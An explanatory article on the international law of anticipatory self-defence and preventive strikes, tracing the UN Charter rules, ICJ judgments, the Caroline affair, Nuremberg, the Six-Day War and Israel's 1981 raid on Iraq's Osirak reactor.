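# Anticipatory self-defence and preventive strikes, from the Caroline to rival AI projects

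## When international law lets a state use force

Anticipatory self-defence is force that a state uses against an attack that is about to happen but has not begun. A preventive strike is force used when no attack is about to happen, against a danger that may arise later, such as a rival's unfinished weapon. Governments and lawyers have argued over how early a state may strike since 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the Caroline, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The argument returned with Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. It now extends to proposals that states sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These disputes start from a few rules in the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty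 that almost every state has joined.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

States once needed no legal reason to go to war. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a commentary on the self-defence clause of the United Nations Charter, explain that before the twentieth century a government that pleaded self-defence usually did so for political effect. The Briand-Kellogg Pact of 1928 outlawed war and left self-defence as the only ground for it. Article 2(4) of the Charter went further by forbidding members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The ban applies whether or not anyone calls the action a war, so it covers even a single air raid.

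The Charter contains two exceptions to its ban on force that still matter. One is authorisation by the fifteen-member Security Council. The Council must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade and communications, or military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. A threat to the peace need not be an attack or anything close to one, so the Council can lawfully authorise force against a danger that is still years away.

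Security Council authorisation can be hard to obtain because a resolution needs nine votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Article 27 obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This duty does not apply to decisions on force under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

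A state can use force in self-defence without a vote of the Security Council. Article 51 protects the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", where "collective" means that other states may help the victim. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and the defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found no duty to report in customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as binding. But it said that a failure to report may indicate that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer observe that states seem to have reported more often since the judgment.

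### An attack under way, an attack about to begin, a weapon still being built

Suppose a state spends five years building a missile. In the sixth year, its leaders decide to fire it at a neighbour. Crews fuel the missile overnight and launch it at dawn. How lawyers classify and judge the neighbour's use of force depends on its timing.

| When the neighbour strikes | Name | Standing in existing law |
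| --- | --- | --- |
| During the five years of building | Preventive strike | Unlawful without Security Council authorisation, on the prevailing view |
| Overnight, as the crews fuel the missile | Anticipatory self-defence | Disputed |
| After the launch, with the attack under way | Self-defence against an armed attack | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
| Two months later, with no further attack coming | Armed reprisal | Unlawful |

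In June 1993, in a real case like the one in the last row, American warships fired 23 cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence in Baghdad in response to an Iraqi attempt to murder former President Bush in Kuwait that April. President Clinton called the raid self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer reject the claim because, even if the plot was an armed attack, neither the attack nor the threat of it still existed two months later.

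The line between building a missile and fuelling it is harder to draw. It depends on imminence, the requirement that an attack be about to happen, which no treaty defines. *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell 2014) finds two elements that recur in state practice and legal writing. The threat must be immediate, and it must be a specific, identifiable attack rather than a general potential for one. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General used this distinction in 2004. It accepted military action against an imminent attack, and its example of a threat that is not imminent was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent.

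Other lawyers give time less weight. Wilmshurst (2005), in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, a statement of the law from the London institute Chatham House, also considers the gravity of the attack, the attacker's capability and whether the attack would come without warning. On this account, a state may use force only when any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself. Some lawyers treat that condition as nearly all that imminence requires. On this "last-window" reading, an attack is imminent at the last chance to stop it, however far off the attack itself is. Wilmshurst nonetheless holds that force against threats that have not yet crystallised "has no basis in international law". Many writers call anticipatory self-defence "pre-emptive", but some governments have also used that word for preventive strikes, so it often leaves unclear which is meant.

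### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

The UN Charter does not define "armed attack". In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice limited the term to the gravest uses of force, judged by an operation's "scale and effects". An invasion will normally qualify, but a mere frontier incident does not. A state can also commit an armed attack by sending irregular fighters across a border, if what they do is as grave as an attack by regular troops. Supplying weapons or logistical help to rebels is not an armed attack, though it may still breach the ban on force.

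This leaves a gap between Article 2(4) and Article 51. A state that suffers a small unlawful use of force may use force on its own territory, respond without force, or complain to the Security Council, but it may not strike back across the border. Nolte and Randelzhofer defend the gap because replies to small incidents can escalate into full wars. Wilmshurst denies that the gap exists, arguing that any use of armed force can be an armed attack and that small size matters mainly as evidence that the attacker made a mistake. Bruno Simma, then a judge of the Court, proposed in 2003 that states may use limited force against lesser attacks. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, most states have not accepted his proposal.

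Legal scholars differ on whether computer sabotage can be an armed attack. In 2005 Wilmshurst confined the term to military force, excluding even a virus that disables a country's control of its water resources. Nolte and Randelzhofer, writing after the Stuxnet worm had made Iranian uranium centrifuges destroy themselves, argue that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its immediate destructive effects compare with those of conventional weapons. They would include the disabling of vital infrastructure that engineers cannot quickly repair. In practice they expect few victims to be able to use the right of self-defence, because a victim can seldom identify the attacker in time.

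A state under armed attack may use force in self-defence only if that force is necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no peaceful or less harmful means would avert or end the attack. Proportionality means that the defensive force must not exceed what is needed for that purpose. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept that repelling an attack may take considerably more force than the attacker used, and that a defender may pursue retreating troops over the border. But the defender may not continue fighting in order to punish the attacker. The text of the Charter does not include these two conditions, which the Court takes from customary law.

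All these rules belong to the law on starting a war, or *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of law, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight and binds both sides, whoever began the war. The word "proportionality" causes some confusion because it appears in both. In *jus ad bellum* it limits the defensive campaign as a whole, while in *jus in bello* it limits the harm that attacks may do to civilians. Because the two bodies of law apply separately, a state acting in lawful self-defence can still commit war crimes, and sparing civilians does not make an aggressor's war lawful.

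### The two readings of Article 51

Under the strict reading, a state may use force only once an attack has begun, because the words "if an armed attack occurs" set a condition. Josef Kunz took this view in 1947, writing that an imminent attack "does not suffice". Under the customary reading, the word "inherent" shows that states kept the right of self-defence they held before 1945, which covered attacks about to begin. Derek Bowett defended this reading in 1958. Its supporters usually take the limits of the right from the Caroline correspondence, in which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming".

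The strict reading fits the plain words better, but the stronger argument for it is that allowing anticipatory force lets the state that wants to strike judge whether an attack is imminent. Outsiders can check the evidence of an attack that has begun, whereas a claim that one is about to begin rests on an inference about another government's intentions. Nolte and Randelzhofer present the worry that, without an objective test of imminence, the decision falls to the discretion of the state concerned, which invites abuse. The usual reply is to demand strong proof instead of banning all anticipatory force. Nolte and Randelzhofer come close to this position, since they would put a heavy burden on the state that strikes first and have it show credible evidence to the Security Council and the General Assembly. This is a real safeguard, but it comes late because the state will normally present its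 evidence after the strike.

The best argument for the customary reading is that some first strikes could destroy the victim's means of defence, and a right that begins only when the attack begins is little use against them. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept this point, and add that nuclear powers can live with tight limits on striking first as long as they could still retaliate after an attack. If they lost that ability, the legal limit would still apply, but states would probably observe it less.

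Supporters of the customary reading also cite *Nicaragua*, where the International Court of Justice found that Article 51 makes sense only if a right of self-defence already existed in custom. Strict readers answer that "inherent" means only that states outside the UN also hold the right and that members may come to their aid. They also object that the older custom had no clear limits. Some writers have used it to justify force in defence of economic interests abroad, the kind of self-help the Charter was meant to end. In the same judgment, the Court also treated an armed attack as necessary for self-defence under customary law. This supports the strict reading less than it seems to, because the parties had argued only about attacks that had allegedly already happened.

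The two camps are closer in practice than in their slogans. As Wilmshurst points out, many strict readers hold that an attack has begun once active preparations are far advanced and the attacker has the intent and the capability. They might well allow the neighbour to hit the missile while the crews are fuelling it, but they would not call the strike anticipatory.

Opinion has moved towards accepting a narrow right of anticipatory self-defence. The UN Secretary-General wrote in 2005 that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, and by 2012 Nolte and Randelzhofer judged that most commentators accepted such a right on terms at least as tight as Webster's. Lubell sees growing support but finds it difficult to pinpoint a majority at any given time. States remain divided, and the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, criticised the 2004 panel for endorsing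 the right. Preventive strikes are unlawful on both the strict and the customary reading, and most states and commentators rejected the broad right that the United States claimed in 2002.

### What the Court has decided and left open

Three judgments of the International Court of Justice dominate this area, and none of them settles whether a state may strike first.

*Nicaragua* (1986) arose from American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and from the mining of Nicaraguan waters in early 1984. The United States pleaded collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. An American reservation prevented the judges from applying the Charter itself, so they decided the case under customary law. They rejected the plea on several grounds:

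- Weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador did not amount to an armed attack on that country, even if Nicaragua had sent them.
- El Salvador publicly declared itself a victim and asked for help only in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began.
- The Salvadoran government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, months before the United States acted, so the American measures were not necessary.
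- The mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations were out of proportion to whatever aid the rebels had received.

Neither side had raised the question of an imminent attack, and the International Court of Justice accordingly "expresses no view on that issue".

The second dispute came out of the Iran–Iraq war. Quimbee's case brief, *Case Concerning Oil Platforms (Iran v. United States)*, recounts that in October 1987 a missile struck a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms that month and others in April 1988. In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to two that a 1955 treaty between the two countries did not excuse the attacks as measures to protect essential security interests. The court explained that to rely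 on self-defence, the United States had to show that Iran had committed an armed attack against it and that its own response was necessary and proportionate, which it had not done.

Much of *Oil Platforms* concerned proof, including proof of who had fired the missile. The judges also called the test of necessity "strict and objective", which means a state cannot rely on its own judgement of what it needed to do. They left open the possibility that mining a single warship might trigger the right of self-defence, and they avoided deciding whether the incidents, singly or together, amounted to an armed attack.

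The judgment most relevant to preventive strikes is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda claimed that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had consented to the presence of Ugandan troops for most of their stay. For the period from 11 September 1998 to 10 July 1999, it claimed self-defence. The Court found no basis for attributing the rebel attacks on Uganda to the Congolese state, and held that Uganda had violated the ban on force. It also criticised Uganda's security aims as "essentially preventative", and declared that Article 51 does not let a state use force to "protect perceived security interests" outside the article's terms (quoted in Lubell). Nolte and Randelzhofer class the criticism of preventive aims as an obiter dictum, a remark not needed for the decision. The judges again declined to rule on self-defence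 against imminent attacks. They also left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces that no state has sent.

### The Six-Day War of 1967

On 5 June 1967 Israel began a war with Egypt by bombing its airfields. Lawyers cite the case more than almost any other in support of anticipatory self-defence, but the terms set out above show why it is awkward evidence. According to Elgawari's *Preemptive Self-Defence in Public International Law*, Israel gave two grounds for the attack, that Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran and that it was threatening to attack.

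Egypt's closure of the straits, which lead to Israel's only port on the Red Sea, could count as an attack already under way. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of a state's ports or coasts, and Nolte and Randelzhofer would count an effective blockade as an armed attack. If that holds for the straits, Israel did not need to rely on anticipatory self-defence, and even someone who reads the right of self-defence strictly could accept its claim, subject to necessity and proportionality. But the definition came seven years after the war, and Egypt had closed one route to one port, while Israel's Mediterranean coast stayed open.

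The threatened attack is the ground relevant to anticipatory self-defence, and it depends on whether Egypt was about to invade, which is disputed. Egypt had moved large forces into Sinai in May 1967. Israel's strike was anticipatory if the Egyptian government meant to invade within days, but preventive if the deployment was a show of strength and no attack was about to begin. Menachem Begin, who had sat in the Israeli cabinet that June, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations did not prove that President Nasser was about to attack, but he still described the war as one of self-defence.

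Wilmshurst says a state must assess in good faith the facts available to it at the time, so Israel could have been wrong about Egypt's plans and still acted lawfully if its belief had a sound basis. Later knowledge of those plans therefore does not fully settle whether Israel's strike was legal. Both the facts and the reactions of other governments are disputed. Lubell reports Thomas Franck's argument that most governments perceived an imminent attack and found Israel's action acceptable, without openly endorsing it. Christine Gray interprets the episode differently. Even if Franck is right, governments tolerated the strike because they believed an attack was close, so their reaction does not support bombing a weapon that a rival has yet to finish.

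## The Caroline affair and the test drawn from it

### The raid of 29 December 1837

In late 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada, led by William Lyon Mackenzie, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River and declared a republic there. The island was Canadian, but most of the men on it were American. According to *Docking the Caroline*, Green's study of the affair's legal standing, they hired the Caroline, a privately owned American steamer of 45 tons, to bring them men and munitions from the New York shore. By the end of December the rebels had held the island for weeks and had shelled the Canadian mainland and ships on the river, according to Waxman's *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (2018), a review of a history of the raid by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese.

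The fullest official defence of the raid is a note of August 1841 by Lord Palmerston, the British Foreign Secretary, which the U.S. Senate printed in 1843. In Palmerston's account, the British commander wanted to stop supplies reaching Navy Island and to deprive the rebels of a way to cross to the mainland. On the night of 29 December, volunteers set out in boats from Chippewa, on the Canadian side. They expected to find the steamer at the island, in British waters, but found it at a wharf at Schlosser, in New York. They fought their way aboard, drove everyone ashore and began to tow the steamer towards Canada. When it proved too heavy, they checked that nobody remained on board, set it on fire and let it drift.

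Later writers exaggerated the story. Many say the burning Caroline went over Niagara Falls, but Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found that it sank a mile or two upstream. Some also report several deaths, though Watt found proof of only one, that of Amos Durfee, an American.

### McLeod's arrest and Webster's letters

The American Secretary of State, John Forsyth, called the raid an "outrage" and asked for an explanation. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, pleaded self-defence. In May 1838 Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, formally demanded redress, arguing that British forces had faced no imminent danger. Palmerston took more than three years to answer.

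The dispute had cooled by November 1840, when New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with murder and arson. According to Watt, McLeod was five or six miles away during the raid. Britain replied that the raid was a public act, so no individual could be tried for it, and Palmerston told Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod. In Lockport, where McLeod was awaiting release on bail, a crowd aimed a twelve-pounder gun at his cell to stop him leaving. Daniel Webster, who became Secretary of State in March 1841, accepted the British argument about McLeod, but the federal government could not take the case away from New York. The state's courts rejected the argument and tried him, and a jury acquitted him. Waxman reports that the American general Winfield Scott had put the risk of war that autumn at 50 per cent. Forcese thinks that figure may be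 much too high.

Webster gave way on McLeod but not on the raid. On 24 April 1841 he wrote to Fox that Britain must show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and also that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". He sent the passage again on 27 July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle its disputes with the United States. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed" on the general principles of law and that the raid had complied with them. He also expressed regret that Britain had not explained and apologised at once. Neither side had changed its view of the facts, but The Spectator reported that September that the correspondence had brought the question "to a compromise", alongside a wider treaty between the two countries.

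### The parts of the formula, applied to the raid

The first half of Webster's formula states when a government may use force, and the second half limits what it may then do. Webster then listed what Britain would have to prove about that night, which makes his general words easier to interpret.

| Webster's words | Modern requirement | What Britain had to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "no choice of means" | Necessity | That warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, and that seizing the steamer was not enough |
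| "instant", "no moment for deliberation" | Imminence | That the raiders could not wait for daylight |
| "nothing unreasonable or excessive" | Proportionality | That they kept within the limits of the necessity, and could not separate the innocent from the guilty |

Britain could argue that the raid was necessary because the American authorities had failed to stop the supplies. Waxman quotes Sir George Arthur, a British official in Canada, who wrote in 1838 that they were "either unable or unwilling" to prevent attacks. They do seem to have been unable. When President Van Buren sent General Scott to the border soon after the raid, largely to stop Americans helping the rebels, Scott had few federal troops and had to rely on state militias whose support for that policy was doubtful. It is harder to see why the British had to go to Schlosser. The raiders had set out to capture the steamer at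 Navy Island, where it regularly called, so they could perhaps have waited for it to return to Canadian waters. But they would then have had to capture it close to the rebels' guns.

On imminence, Palmerston wrote that the commanders acted at once because every hour mattered. But he said they attacked at night because a surprised crew would resist less and fewer people would be hurt. This may be a good reason for a night attack, but it does not meet Webster's demand for proof that the raiders could not wait until morning.

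Britain's case is better on proportionality. The raiders destroyed one vessel that was supplying an attack, and then left. Webster objected that they had attacked unarmed, sleeping men and burned the steamer without caring who was aboard, but Palmerston disputed these facts. Lawyers would now also ask, under the law on conduct in war, whether the raiders took enough care to spare civilians. Webster's test, which limits the right of self-defence, compares the force used with the need that justified it. Green finds that most governments now do the same, though they also look at the scale of the original attack. The formula gives little guidance on how to measure proportionality, since "excessive" could mean excessive relative to the need or to the original attack.

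### How a diplomatic letter came to be treated as law

Webster was arguing one government's case in one dispute. Waxman quotes Forcese as saying that the affair "is remembered by chance, and not design". He adds that its fame is due partly to the standing of Webster and Ashburton, and partly to a long chain of writers citing one another, sometimes with the facts wrong. The American jurist John Bassett Moore included the affair in his 1906 digest of international law. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings argued that it had turned self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine.

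After the Second World War, the judges at Nuremberg used the formula in deciding the case against the leaders of Nazi Germany. The defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. According to the text of the judgment on the history site PHDN, the judges stated that preventive action on foreign territory is justified only by "an instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defense", and cited the Caroline from Moore's digest. Forcese's *Remembering the Caroline* describes this part of the trial as the first thorough treatment of self-defence after the war.

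The judges then examined what German commanders had written before the invasion. In a memorandum of October 1939, Admiral Raeder wrote of improving Germany's strategic position and did not mention forestalling anyone. In March 1940 General Jodl noted in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse". The judges concluded that the planners had hoped at most to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", not to forestall an imminent landing. The Allies had their own plans for Norway, but according to PHDN's text, the judges found that Germany had made its plans long before and had invaded to gain bases against Britain and France. They also rejected the defence's claim that Germany alone could decide whether preventive action was necessary.

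The Nuremberg judgment on Germany's invasion of Norway is in some ways better authority for the test than Webster and Ashburton's letters. The judges used independent evidence to decide whether a first strike met the test, whereas the two men had agreed to differ about the facts. But the judges assumed that the test was law, citing a digest without showing that states had accepted the test.

### Doubts about its authority

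There are good reasons to doubt that the formula was law in 1842. War was then lawful, and governments that used force in peacetime relied on a loose right of self-preservation. Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 because it feared that Napoleon would attack from Denmark. The United States had invaded Spanish Florida in 1817 and called it self-defence. Green thinks neither action would have passed Webster's test, so Webster was holding Britain to a stricter standard than his own government had observed. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, classed the British argument as a plea of "necessity" rather than self-defence. Necessity is a separate excuse that does not depend on the other state having done anything wrong.

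An exchange of letters between two governments could not make law for every other state. Customary law requires general practice, and for a long time states did not follow Webster's test. In 1923, for example, Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after an Italian was assassinated. The international council that dealt with the dispute held the occupation lawful without considering whether it was proportionate.

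Some critics add that Ashburton accepted Webster's wording only as a diplomatic concession. Both men certainly wanted a settlement. Green gives this objection little weight, because governments nearly always have political reasons for the legal positions they take, and customary law could not exist if those reasons disqualified the positions.

The objection to the Caroline precedent that matters most for anticipatory self-defence is that the rebels had invaded Canadian territory and opened fire weeks before the raid. In 1842 the English lawyer Robert Phillimore defended the raid as a response to rebels who "fired day and night upon the British frontier", a passage Forcese quotes in *The Merits of the Case*. Forcese finds it "astonishing" that later lawyers made the affair a precedent for striking before an attack. Waxman agrees, and admits to having made the same mistake. The raid is therefore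 poor evidence for the customary reading of Article 51, though supporters of that reading can still cite Webster's wording and the judgment at Nuremberg.

Green replies that these objections are mostly about the wrong period. Even if the formula was not law in 1842, states could have made it law by adopting it later, just as a treaty can grow into custom that binds states outside it. He looked at what governments have said and done since 1945 and found that they seldom mention the Caroline. When he was writing in 2006, the International Court of Justice had never cited it in its cases on self-defence, even in *Nicaragua*, which it decided on custom. Yet governments that claim self-defence almost always say that their action was necessary and proportionate. The Court's judgments apply the same two requirements, and both are easy to find in Webster's letter.

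The modern rules are looser than Webster's wording. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain's survival was not at stake, and 23 days passed before it responded with force. Most governments still accepted the response as self-defence. Green concludes that the formula is the origin of the present law and a useful guide to it, but that lawyers should stop quoting it as the law.

His argument from later practice supports necessity and proportionality well, but it gives weaker support for using force against an attack that has not begun. Governments rarely claim such a right, and those that do generally insist that the threat is imminent, as Jordan did in 1958 when British troops arrived to protect it. Many others reject any self-defence before an attack. The practice suggests that a state claiming this right must at least show imminence, but it does not establish that an imminent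 threat makes the claim valid.

### Whether imminence is only evidence of necessity

Webster wrote of an instant *necessity*, not an instant attack, and his formula does not use the word "imminent". In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), the US Army lawyer Oakley argues from this that imminence is relevant but not a separate condition, and that the test is whether a state needs to use force now. A minor border skirmish may be imminent without making force necessary, and a more distant attack may require action today.

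Oakley would let a state use force on three conditions:

- Someone has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something equivalent to one.
- Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable.
- Competent intelligence suggests that armed action is presently required to protect national security.

These conditions can be stricter than a loose test of imminence. In 2018, shortly before he became US National Security Adviser, John Bolton argued that the United States could lawfully strike North Korea because the threat was imminent. Oakley answers that, whatever the timing of the threat, the United States still appeared to have a choice of means, since diplomacy later led to high-level talks.

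The argument is most persuasive where waiting would make defence impossible. Suppose a government learns that a hostile neighbour has decided to attack it in three months with missiles from a submarine. The submarine sails tomorrow, and nobody will be able to find it once it is at sea. If imminence depends on the date of the attack, the government has to let the submarine leave and wait for the missiles. If necessity is the test, the government may be able to strike tonight, which is the more sensible answer.

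In those three months the neighbour might back down, or other states might persuade it to. A government that strikes tonight has to show that neither was likely, which is harder the further off the attack is. Imminence is evidence of necessity because negotiation obviously will not stop missiles that are minutes from launch.

Now suppose that the neighbour has built the submarine but has neither decided nor threatened to use it. Tonight is still the last chance to destroy it, but the government cannot identify any attack that the strike would prevent, so Oakley's first condition fails and the strike is preventive. Necessity can make up for an attack being distant in time only if there is evidence that someone plans to attack.

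The weakest part of Oakley's test is the phrase "national security interests" in his third condition. It could cover much more than stopping an attack, and the International Court of Justice rejected a right that broad in the Congo case. Oakley accepts that governments might abuse a test of necessity, but replies that a government willing to invent a necessity could also invent an imminent threat. He also relies on the duty to report to the Security Council.

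His first reply is only partly convincing. Suzanne Raine's essay *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*, in Engelsberg Ideas, points out that even a claim of imminence usually depends on scant intelligence about an enemy's intentions. But outsiders may at least be able to see preparations for an attack. A government that claims it will have no later chance to defend itself is also predicting its own future capabilities, and it will seldom want to publish the evidence for that prediction.

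## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The Israeli government argued that once the reactor was running it would be too late to bomb it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Syria, and the Council did nothing. Neither Iraq nor Syria had a nuclear weapon or was about to attack Israel, so both raids were preventive strikes.

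### The reactor, the inspectors and the timing of the raid

A reactor can be a step towards a bomb because it turns some of its uranium into plutonium. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) recounts that Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

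Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Under the plans for Osirak, inspectors would visit every two to four weeks. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. Reiter adds that Iraq would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one bomb. This would also have used far more fuel than research needed, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

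Estimates of the reactor's output varied widely. The last column below shows how long Iraq would have needed to collect 5 kg of plutonium, enough only for a very advanced bomb that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA, 1983 | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
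| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

These figures reflect only the reactor's physical capacity, and Iraq could not have produced that much plutonium with French technicians in the building. The CIA thought that Iraq could raise output to 10 kg a year by surrounding the core with extra uranium, but that the IAEA or the French would notice. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

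Israel distrusted the inspections, with some reason. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, although some French technicians stayed and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could produce plutonium between visits. France had also delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, though it wanted to switch to a fuel that was useless for weapons. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, some estimates in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb and others only a year or two.

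Iraq had fought Israel in several wars, which made the pessimistic estimates more frightening. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Prime Minister Menachem Begin as saying soon after the raid that, had Israel stood by, Saddam "would have produced his three, four, five bombs" and there would have been another Holocaust. Israel had tried other ways of stopping the project before the raid. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them.

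Israel said it struck before the reactor was running to avoid radioactive contamination, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. A working reactor contains intensely radioactive material that bombs can scatter, and Baghdad was close by. This explains the timing well, but it shows only that Israel was about to lose one safe way of destroying the reactor. Before Iraq could attack with a nuclear weapon, it still had to divert plutonium, separate it from the spent fuel, build a warhead and decide to use it. Other governments could have intervened at several of these points, most easily by cutting off the fuel. Even on the last-window reading, Israel would have needed to show that such interventions had no real chance of working.

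The raid itself lasted less than two minutes. Eight F-16s dropped the bombs, which killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

### Israel's legal case and the answers to it

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Israel had exercised its inherent right of self-defence. Iraq had joined the war against Israel in 1948, had never signed an armistice, and still considered itself at war. Israel had spent years trying to persuade France and others to stop the project. Blum also argued that lawyers had to read the right of self-defence more broadly in the nuclear age, because a small country might not survive a first nuclear strike and so could not wait for one.

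Even the customary reading of Article 51 requires an imminent attack, so Blum's case depended on his last argument, that nuclear weapons justify acting much earlier. The argument that a lasting state of war permitted raids on reactors is too broad, because it would also have allowed Iraq to bomb Dimona, the Israeli reactor that international inspectors were not allowed to check. Fuhrmann reports that Libya looked for partners for a retaliatory raid on Dimona after 1981, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested.

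Every member of the Council rejected Israel's case, but for different reasons. Mexico read Article 51 strictly and added that the Charter had abolished preventive war, a doctrine that let powerful states decide for themselves what threatened them. Britain and Sierra Leone left room for anticipatory self-defence but objected that the threat was not imminent. The British ambassador, using wording from the Caroline test, said that Israel had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity. The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrowest reason, saying that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her objection concerned necessity and left the question of timing open.

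The UN Security Council did not choose among these reasons in *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted on 19 June. The resolution quotes the ban on force in Article 2(4) and condemns the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, but mentions neither Article 51 nor self-defence. It therefore does not show that the Council rejected all anticipatory force, or that it accepted such force against imminent attacks. The Council's members did agree that Israel had acted unlawfully in bombing a reactor that was under inspection and had not yet started operating.

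The resolution's demands were almost all on Israel:

- **Israel** was to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future, and urgently to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. The Council noted that it had never joined the NPT.
- **Iraq** was entitled to "appropriate redress" for the damage. The Council recognised its right to a peaceful nuclear programme and noted the IAEA's testimony that inspections there had been satisfactory. It asked Iraq for nothing.

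The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system, since Israel had bombed a country that accepted inspections. But the Council imposed no sanctions. According to the Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*, a collection of government documents, President Reagan had approved a strategy on 12 June of condemning Israel harshly while opposing any punishment. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* noted Israel's refusal to comply with the Council and went further than the Council had by calling the raid an "act of aggression".

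In the days after the raid, Begin said that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, and that the raid would be a precedent for future Israeli governments. This policy, which became known as the Begin doctrine, commits Israel to act once a hostile state is close to obtaining such weapons, whether or not that state plans to attack. It is therefore a policy of preventive strikes, which Resolution 487 told Israel to avoid. Later Israeli governments applied the doctrine in Syria and against Iran.

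### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

American intelligence analysts, who did not know what Saddam was doing in secret, disagreed from the start about the effect of Israel's 1981 raid. In August 1981 the State Department judged that the raid had set Iraq back only temporarily and might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in acquiring nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The CIA assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the setback significant and said that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

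The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on several new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". Before June 1981 Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, The National Interest). Saddam's interest came and went, and he had not secured a budget or an organisation for the work. The raid gave Iraqi scientists who wanted a weapons programme the chance to persuade him. By September 1981 Iraq had set up a well-funded programme with its own staff, hidden from inspectors.

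But she also found that losing Osirak pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder than making plutonium. The programme was grossly inefficient, but she concludes that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn how to run a larger reactor hidden from inspectors, and had never meant to make its bomb plutonium at Osirak itself.

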